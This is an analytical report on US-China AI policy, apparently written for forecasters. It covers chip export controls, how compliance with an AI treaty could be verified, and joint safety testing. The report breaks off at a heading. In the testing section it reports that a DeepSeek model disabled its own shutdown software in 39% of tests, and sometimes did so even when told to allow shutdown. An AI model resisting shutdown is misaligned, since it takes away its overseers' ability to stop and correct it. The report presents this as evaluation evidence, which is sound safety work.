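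The rules also set out how BIS reviews license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case" review an applicant has a real chance. BIS can therefore loosen the controls a great deal by moving from the first to the second, without removing anything from the list.

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

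### From the first controls to the H200

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Its stated aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own for military use. The first rules did not cover chips that exchanged data slowly enough with other chips, so Nvidia modified its chips to qualify and sold them in China. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced that test with one based on computing power relative to a chip's size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries.

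A third round of controls, on 2 December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. BIS also added more than 140 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In the same month, China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment.

US policy then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and sales stopped. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

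On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. A January 2026 rule then moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Pillsbury, an American law firm, the rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries.

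### The rule of 16 November 2026

Export controls had mostly applied to physical shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Thailand. The Commerce Department's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, targets that practice. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

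Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s) to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

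The other part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry had used similarly harsh language before. In October 2023 it accused Washington of abusing export controls, according to Business Today's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023), and Xi travelled to Woodside a month later.

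China's actions were milder. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban by two months. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining the option to escalate. According to the same article, Xi also has a domestic motive, since he wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

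### The controls beside the AI talks

| Change in US controls | Nearest step in AI diplomacy | What happened to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened, 17 October 2023 | Woodside, 29 days later | The leaders agreed to hold talks on AI |
| Tightened, 2 December 2024 | Lima, 16 days earlier | No formal discussion of AI risks until May 2026 |
| Loosened, 13 January 2026 | Beijing, four months later | The leaders agreed to a dialogue |
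| Guidance on subsidiaries, 31 May 2026 | China's announcement of the dialogue, 12 days earlier | The first session took place in September |
| Tightened, 16 November 2026 | Shenzhen, three days later | Xi called for more coordination on AI safety |

Only the December 2024 controls came before a long silence, and the arrival of a new US president seven weeks later explains that silence better than the controls do. The pattern is partly due to timing, since officials spend months preparing rules, while leaders tend to meet around the annual summits in November.

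The timing of the November 2026 rule, for example, is weak evidence of what Washington wanted from Xi that week. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* had already described a draft with some of the same provisions. The final push apparently came from a US scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this.

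The controls have affected what the two sides discuss (in Geneva, though apparently not in September) more than whether they meet. The SI Dialogue itself is a better test. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed a separate round for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that round took place. If Beijing cancelled it because of the chip rule, that would be stronger evidence than anything in the table.

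Washington has tightened some chip control in every year since 2022, so forecasters should expect it to do so again. Suppose the chance of at least one tightening in a given year is 80% if a treaty is coming and 90% if not. A year with a tightening has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which lowers a 14% forecast to about 13%. A year without one has a ratio of 2, which would raise the forecast to 25%. For 2026, China's restraint after the November rule roughly offsets the one-point fall, so the forecast stays at 14%.

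### Why the same change can mean opposite things

Tighter controls lower trust. Beijing has less reason to believe that Washington wants a shared limit on AI when American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead. But a new control also gives Washington something it can offer to relax in negotiations.

At the end of September 2025, the US extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, a change known as the affiliates rule. In October, China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new measure. The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. The deal shows that the two governments can bargain over export controls, though each suspended its control only in return for the other's suspension, and neither made a promise about AI.

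The same bargain may be harder to strike later. Kelly and Hirson argue in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* that the truce rests on each side's ability to damage the other's economy, and that both are trying to make themselves less vulnerable. Bessent promised in late 2025 to reduce US dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, or some time in 2027. China expects to end its reliance on American chips over several years. If either succeeds, the other will have less to offer in exchange for commitments on AI.

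Looser controls are no easier to interpret. Looking ahead to 2026, Kelly and Hirson wrote that selling advanced AI chips to China would be a clear sign that the separation of the US and Chinese technology sectors was easing. The H200 decision partly fits this, but Washington asked for a share of the revenue rather than any commitment on AI, so it may have given up something it could have used in negotiations.

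Sales could also make a treaty harder or easier to monitor, depending on which chips the buyer would otherwise have used. Inspectors would need to know where most of the powerful chips are, which is easier while a few companies design nearly all of them and exporters need a licence to ship them. Location checks built into the chips could also help. A licensed sale creates a record of the buyer and its remote users, which smuggling does not. If Washington refuses to sell, Chinese companies will use more domestic chips, which do not appear in US export licence records.

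The November rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers and add up how much computing power each group of customers receives. A treaty that limited training would need similar accounting. But Washington designed these checks to keep computing power away from China, and they do not measure how much American developers use. Beijing would probably reject them as a model for a treaty unless they applied to both countries.

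### Orders and shipments

A rule change lets a company apply for a licence, but no chips ship until BIS grants it and a customer places an order. A forecaster should therefore track each of these steps.

Far fewer H200s are sold to China than US rules allow. In November, The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) described shipments to China as limited. Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He has an interest in presenting US policy as strict, but his explanation is plausible, since China had also discouraged purchases of the H20. The January 2026 opening of H200 sales has so far brought the two countries' AI industries little closer.

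Chinese developers still seem to want American hardware despite the few orders, since they were renting better chips overseas than Washington would let them buy. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that rented overseas capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The White House has said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

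If H200 orders rise after the February deadline, it may simply be because Chinese companies have lost access to rented Blackwell chips. The increase would be a sign of better relations only if Chinese officials also stopped discouraging purchases.

It is also unclear how strictly Washington will enforce the November rule. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the rule in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* but said its effect would depend on enforcement. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve most of them or almost none without changing the rule. The number of licences it grants by the spring will be more informative than the announcement.

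### Changes that would move the forecast

The clearest positive sign would be a deal in which Washington eases chip controls and China accepts a published commitment on AI development. Suppose the chance of such a deal in 2027 is 20% if a treaty is coming and 4% if not. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and the deal would raise the forecast from 14% to about 45%. A deal that exchanged chips for soybeans or rare earths would justify hardly any change.

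Such a deal is at least administratively possible. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so Bessent leads both the AI talks and one of the bodies behind the newest control. He could offer to suspend the rule without asking Congress, as the administration did with the affiliates rule.

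Congress could take away a president's option to trade export controls for Chinese commitments by putting the controls into law. One bill to watch is the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If it passed, a president might need a new law to trade those controls away.

The next possible sign of worsening relations is the expiry of the trade truce on 10 January 2027, which would end both the tariff relief and China's pause on its newest rare-earth controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, which makes another extension harder to negotiate.

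| Date | Event | Effect on a 14% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The truce lapses | Falls to about 8% |
| 10 January 2027 | The two sides extend it | Rises to about 15% |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of the minerals ban ends | Count together with the truce |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for overseas data centres to obtain licences | None until BIS's decisions are known |

The first two figures assume that the chance of a lapse is 10% if a treaty is coming and 20% if not. A lapse matters for AI mainly because Bessent and He Lifeng run both sets of talks. If the lapse lasted only a few days while they kept negotiating, the forecast should fall by one or two percentage points at most.

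If the truce ended and the minerals ban returned, both would probably have the same cause, so a forecaster should lower the estimate only once. If China instead restored the ban while the truce held, and said it was retaliating only over chips, that would be consistent with its behavior since 2024. If it also suspended the SI Dialogue or the work on the incident channel, it would no longer be keeping the chip dispute separate from AI safety, and the forecast should fall by at least as much as it would if the truce lapsed.

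## Technology for checking compliance

In four of the five successful treaties among the historical cases, both sides had accepted a method for checking compliance. No such method exists yet for AI. Companies already use software that reports where chips are, but methods for checking what the chips are doing are still mostly designs and small trials.

### What inspectors would need to know

A treaty might ban training runs above a certain size unless the model passes agreed safety tests. Inspectors would then need to know where the chips are, how much computing power each run uses, whether the chips are training a model or doing other work, and whether anyone is hiding a data centre.

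The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns these needs into four tests. Are a developer's declarations true? Do the declared activities follow the rules? Is the developer using its known data centres for anything it hasn't declared? Does it have data centres that nobody knows about? The paper covers only activities that need thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out small companies and home computers.

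A violator can choose which check to evade, so the weakest check largely determines how well the whole system detects violations. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time and a hidden data centre 40% of the time, a rational violator would build a hidden data centre, and better checks on declared training runs would barely improve detection.

The amount of computing in a run is a simple product:

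operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

If 10,000 H200 chips run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that declares a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations still has to account for the other third. A treaty could instead limit the combined speed of a developer's chips, an option that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also describes. That would be easier to check, because inspectors could mostly just count chips, but it would also restrict developers who use the same chips for harmless work.

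### Registries and location checks

A registry is a list of chips and their owners. The treaty imagined in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier. Governments would report each chip's location and specifications, and the machines that make the chips, to an international body. Owners could keep chips only in places such as factories, warehouses and data centres, and chips could be in transit only for a limited time.

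The registry is only useful if chips can't leave a factory unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that companies document every transfer along the supply chain and that inspectors monitor chip factories with cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews. A treaty with China would need such inspections at Chinese factories too. Chips sold before the registry opened would be harder to find.

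Location checks test whether a registered chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is a poor choice because its signals can be faked and often don't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative measures signal delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

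maximum distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and the server receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 km from Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so 600 km is more realistic. A reply from China's Hainan Island, about 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not there. It could still be in Indonesia or southern Thailand. A second server in another city would narrow the area.

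An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. The method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

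Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, but the method depends on a secret key inside each chip, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

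Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking would not work at scale and that owners could route the signals through other computers. Rerouting defeats a simple check of internet addresses, but it can't make a chip seem closer in a check that times the chip's replies, because it only adds delay. His stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't show whom it serves. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

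### Signed reports from secure hardware

To learn what a chip is doing, inspectors could ask the chip. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work:

1. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software.
2. That software keeps a record of the chip's work, such as the programs it ran and the models it used.
3. The chip signs the record with a private key that its owner can't read or change.
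4. A protected computer compares the record with the developer's declaration and tells inspectors only whether the two match.

The last step uses Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. Inspectors can therefore test a developer's model without seeing it or revealing their tests. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this feature. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

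Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Inspectors would also have to trust the supplier, because a Chinese inspector can't easily confirm that an American chip's reports are accurate, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. Developers might also have to replace older chips that lack the necessary features, which would take years.

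### Recomputing part of a training run

Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. During the run, the developer would save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Afterward, inspectors would pick some intervals at random. For each interval, they would load the starting snapshot in a secure cluster, train it with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

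*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customers who pay a company to adapt a model for them. The procedure allows small numerical differences, because two machines can round the same calculation differently.

Random samples are powerful even when they are small. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

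1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find a false one about 95% of the time. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if only 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks would detect them with 96% confidence. These numbers don't depend on how many records there are, so a larger run doesn't need more checks.

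Baker and colleagues note that verification methods often rely on random sampling, and cite a 2023 paper by Shavit as an example. But sampling can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Even for declared runs, inspectors still lack reliable tests for code and data that a developer has designed to make a false record look reproducible.

In theory, a developer could avoid recomputation by supplying a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the extra computation required of the developer as the main obstacle, because producing a proof means redoing every intermediate step in much slower arithmetic. The paper reviews 20 specialised hardware designs for speeding up such proofs and finds that only three had been tried on machine learning, all on an older type of image model. Proofs of a whole frontier training run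 are probably many years away.

### Monitoring the network

A developer has to get data into a data centre and results out. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every connection between an AI cluster and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes. The developer would keep the data and have to produce any record inspectors later selected. The device would also overwrite the parts of each message that could carry hidden information, including the message's exact timing.

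The design is attractive for a treaty between rivals because the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The developer can watch the line that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves on it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique can assure two parties that a chip is free of deliberate flaws when the adversary is highly capable.

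The design has not been built. Its developers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a modest amount for parts. The design would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Inspectors would also have to guard the building to make sure it had no other connection.

Devices inside the data centre could monitor the traffic between chips more directly. The best-known proposals are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A device vetted by both sides would sit next to the chips, intercept the data they exchange and check it against the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

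Network equipment can also show or limit what kind of work the chips do. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. A cap on the speed of connections between groups of chips could therefore make a large training run impractically slow without affecting ordinary services. The cap may become less useful if developers learn to train models with less communication between groups.

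### Inspectors, power meters and satellites

Some methods need little new technology. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes inspectors who visit declared data centres, compare chip identifiers with the registry and examine activity logs. It cites the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on containers of nuclear material, which show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers physical visits effective but too expensive to use routinely. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

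Power meters inside a data centre can help check how much computing a developer declares. If a developer says its chips were idle in March but the meters show them drawing full power, something is missing from the declaration. Meters can't measure small amounts of work precisely, though, and researchers still need better models of how much power a given task should use.

Power use and satellite images, which can be monitored from outside a site, are most useful for finding large sites. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, and the heavy electrical and cooling equipment this requires is difficult to hide. But a site with 5,000 chips needs only 7 megawatts and could look like an ordinary data centre or a factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

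People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Whistleblower programmes are simple, and governments could set them up now. Their effectiveness would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so the programmes would probably work least well against a secret military project. Governments will also use their own intelligence agencies, whether or not a treaty mentions them.

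### How ready the methods are

The main assessments agree that states could eventually verify an agreement, but that much of the technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues find plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but expect that violators could get around the chip and network methods until research makes substantial progress. They say readiness depends on funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the designs.

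Harack and colleagues (2025) are a little more optimistic in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They call one approach workable if the parties install simple verification hardware in data centres and build one data centre that both sides can trust to run confidential checks. They see much less chance of regulating AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones monitor chips or help with administration. Three that a treaty would need most are still in research and development: meters built into chips, proofs of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches.

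| Method | What it checks | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who has the chips | Feasible now, but no international registry |
| Signal delay | Where a chip is | Demonstrated |
| Signed reports | What a chip did | Components exist, but not secure enough |
| Recomputed samples | Whether a declared run is genuine | Research |
| Device at the network edge | Whether undeclared results leave | Designed, not built |
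| On-site inspection | Chips, logs and seals | Feasible now |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Available now, with uncertain results |

For a treaty that binds both countries before January 2030, methods that fit existing chips matter more than better ones that need new chips. If engineers took six months to build a network device, a year to test it and another year to install it, they would finish in mid-2029. That leaves little room for delay, and nobody has announced such a schedule. However, the countries could start the treaty with inspectors and power meters and add network devices later.

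Any verification system would also need regular updates, because as chips and algorithms improve, a developer can do more with fewer chips and hide them more easily. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently prevent a particular capability. They see its role as monitoring frontier AI development while other countries prepare.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. The Chip Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips before companies export them. The aim is to stop smuggling to China and is unrelated to a treaty.

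The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), senators had added the act to their version of the annual defence bill by November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the act.

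On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defence package. Congress has passed this package every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the package becomes law in December, the Commerce Department would have until about June 2027 to issue the first requirements, assuming the final text keeps the 180-day deadline that Legis1, a site that follows Congress, found in the House bill.

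The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters suggest, and it would show where a chip is but not how it is being used. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that companies could comply through location signals, inspections or their own written statements. CSET concluded in September that signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a "kill switch".

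Nvidia has acted before the law required it to. In March an industry group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports Nvidia's 30 November announcement that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software.

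The software collects data from servers and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)). Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips. But Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties.

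None of this should move the forecast much. Congress would probably pass the Act whether or not a treaty is coming, so the likelihood ratio of its passage is close to 1. The Act would normalise location checks and train engineers to run them, but Beijing is unlikely to accept a system that an American company operates to enforce American export controls. The same defence package also contains two other bills that would tighten those controls.

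### Milestones for a forecaster

Announcements about verification are easier to compare against five milestones:

- **Working prototype:** the method runs on a real AI cluster under normal load, and its developers publish the results.
- **Independent adversarial test:** an outside team with access to the hardware tries to defeat it and publishes what happened.
- **Commercial installation:** a company uses it on a large fleet, say 100,000 chips.
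- **Legal mandate:** a law requires it and the requirement is in force.
- **Acceptance by both countries' engineers:** experts chosen by Washington and Beijing test the same method and sign the same report.

| Milestone | Checks on where chips are | Checks on what chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | Yes | Parts only |
| Independent adversarial test | No public result known | No public result known |
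| Commercial installation | Yes, by Nvidia's count | No |
| Legal mandate | Close, in the US | No |
| Acceptance by both countries' engineers | No | No |

Progress in the right-hand column is better evidence, because a treaty on AI development would depend on it.

| Event in 2027, for checks on what chips do | Likelihood ratio | A forecast of 14% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 1.05 | 15% |
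| Passes an independent adversarial test | 1.2 | 16% |
| Commercial installation | 1.3 | 17% |
| US legal mandate | 1.5 | 20% |
| Acceptance by both countries' engineers | 2 | 25% |

These ratios are guesses, and a forecaster shouldn't multiply them, because a method that reaches one milestone has usually passed the earlier ones. The last figure assumes a 10% chance of a joint report in 2027 if a treaty is coming and a 5% chance if not. If 2027 passed without a report, the forecast would therefore fall only to about 13%.

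The ratio for an agreement between American and Chinese engineers is only 2 because past agreements between scientists led to a treaty slowly or not at all. The 1958 agreement on detecting nuclear tests came five years before a treaty, and the 1946 agreement on atomic control led to none.

### Is verification really the obstacle?

Many researchers in this field argue that states won't limit their own AI without proof that rivals are doing the same, and some politicians reason this way too. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The long dispute over inspectors before the Limited Test Ban Treaty shows that such doubts can delay an agreement that both sides partly want.

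The opposing argument is that governments with enough political will can manage with crude methods. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, was agreed without any means of verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that requires owners to switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. That would be enormously expensive, but it wouldn't require new inventions.

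A simple model can show what each view implies. In this model, an agreement needs both willing governments and workable checks, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the two.

| Main obstacle | Willing governments | Workable checks | Forecast now | If checks rise to 90% | If willingness rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political will | 20% | 70% | 14% | 18% | 63% |
| Verification | 70% | 20% | 14% | 63% | 18% |

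Both views fit today's forecast of 14%, but they lead to very different updates. Someone who thinks the forecast is low because compliance is hard to verify should raise it a lot after a technical breakthrough in verification, but hardly at all if the US government becomes more open to an agreement.

The evidence from 2026 favours political will as the main obstacle. Trump objected to the limits themselves when he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and neither government has offered to accept limits if the other can prove compliance. A forecaster who gives this view a weight of 90% should raise the forecast to 22.5% (0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 63%) if both sides accept a method. The table of milestones gives 25% because governments that send engineers to a joint test also show some political will.

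The technical and political obstacles aren't fully separate. Harack and colleagues argue that investment in verification can make agreements politically possible by lowering their cost and the security risks of inspection. A government can also demand perfect verification because it doesn't want a treaty, so its spending on verification is a better guide to its motives than its statements. If lack of proof were really holding Washington or Beijing back, either could pay for the few months of engineering that a demonstration device needs and invite the other side to try to break it.

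## Chinese participation in AI testing

American and Chinese specialists could test AI models together long before their governments agree on any limits. In a joint test, organizations from two or more countries give the same model the same tasks and compare results. Joint testing requires no law or inspectors, and either side can stop at any time.

### Why testing might come before rules

A treaty against dangerous models would need a shared definition of danger, and small changes in a test can alter the result. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 evaluations on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled software intended to shut it down in 39% of tests. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it did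 so in 2%. If an American team ran one version of the test and a Chinese team ran the other, they could disagree about whether the model resists human control even though both had measured correctly.

Joint tests would also create working contacts between technical staff. Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on mismatched delegations. The US sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts. A joint test would require both sides to send people who know how to run it.

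The two sides would also get some practice handling secrets. Testers who find that a model can break into a bank's network have to warn the developer and the other government without helping criminals. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem with more sensitive information.

### The network of safety institutes

In November 2023, China joined the US, the UK and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to cooperate on testing new models.

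China has also remained outside the main network of government testing bodies. Ten members founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members meeting in San Diego in December 2025 renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The membership had not changed by July 2026, when UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

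The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run at least three joint exercises. It reports that in the first, members tested a model on two software platforms and compared their methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, covers the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

The third exercise, on AI agents, shows how hard it is to produce comparable results even among friendly governments. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages including Mandarin. The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. Two other models, used as judges, disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time.

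In a separate set of hacking tests, changing a setting that controls randomness made one model less accurate but barely affected another. Software faults also occurred in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. These problems matter little in a research exercise, but if a treaty banned any model that failed, the model's developer would have good grounds to dispute the result.

The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include neither a Chinese body nor the US. So even if China joined, its testers might not work with American ones. A forecaster should look for both countries on an exercise's participant list, rather than on the membership list.

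### Testing inside China

China's closest counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new government agency. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment article that calls the association an AI safety institute built by some of China's top AI thinkers.

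A coalition of researchers can run tests but can't order a company to delay a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the US, the people with the skills to evaluate models are often not the officials with the authority to make decisions. In the US, no single institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China about risk. If the two governments agreed to test a model, they would first have to decide who was allowed to test it.

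Chinese companies have made voluntary promises about testing. Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, joined international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic ones through an industry alliance in December 2024. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Several American developers use similar thresholds, so experts in the two countries have comparable concepts to start from.

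Published safety results are scarce, though. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, but private tests are of little use to forecasters. A rise in the published share to, say, 30% would suggest that the companies were taking their promises seriously.

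Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in July 2026 to address problems such as data leaks and false answers. Tests for data leaks would overlap with the network's third exercise. A treaty on frontier AI would depend more on tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, so the subjects officials add to the benchmark will be more informative than its launch.

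### Testing without cooperation

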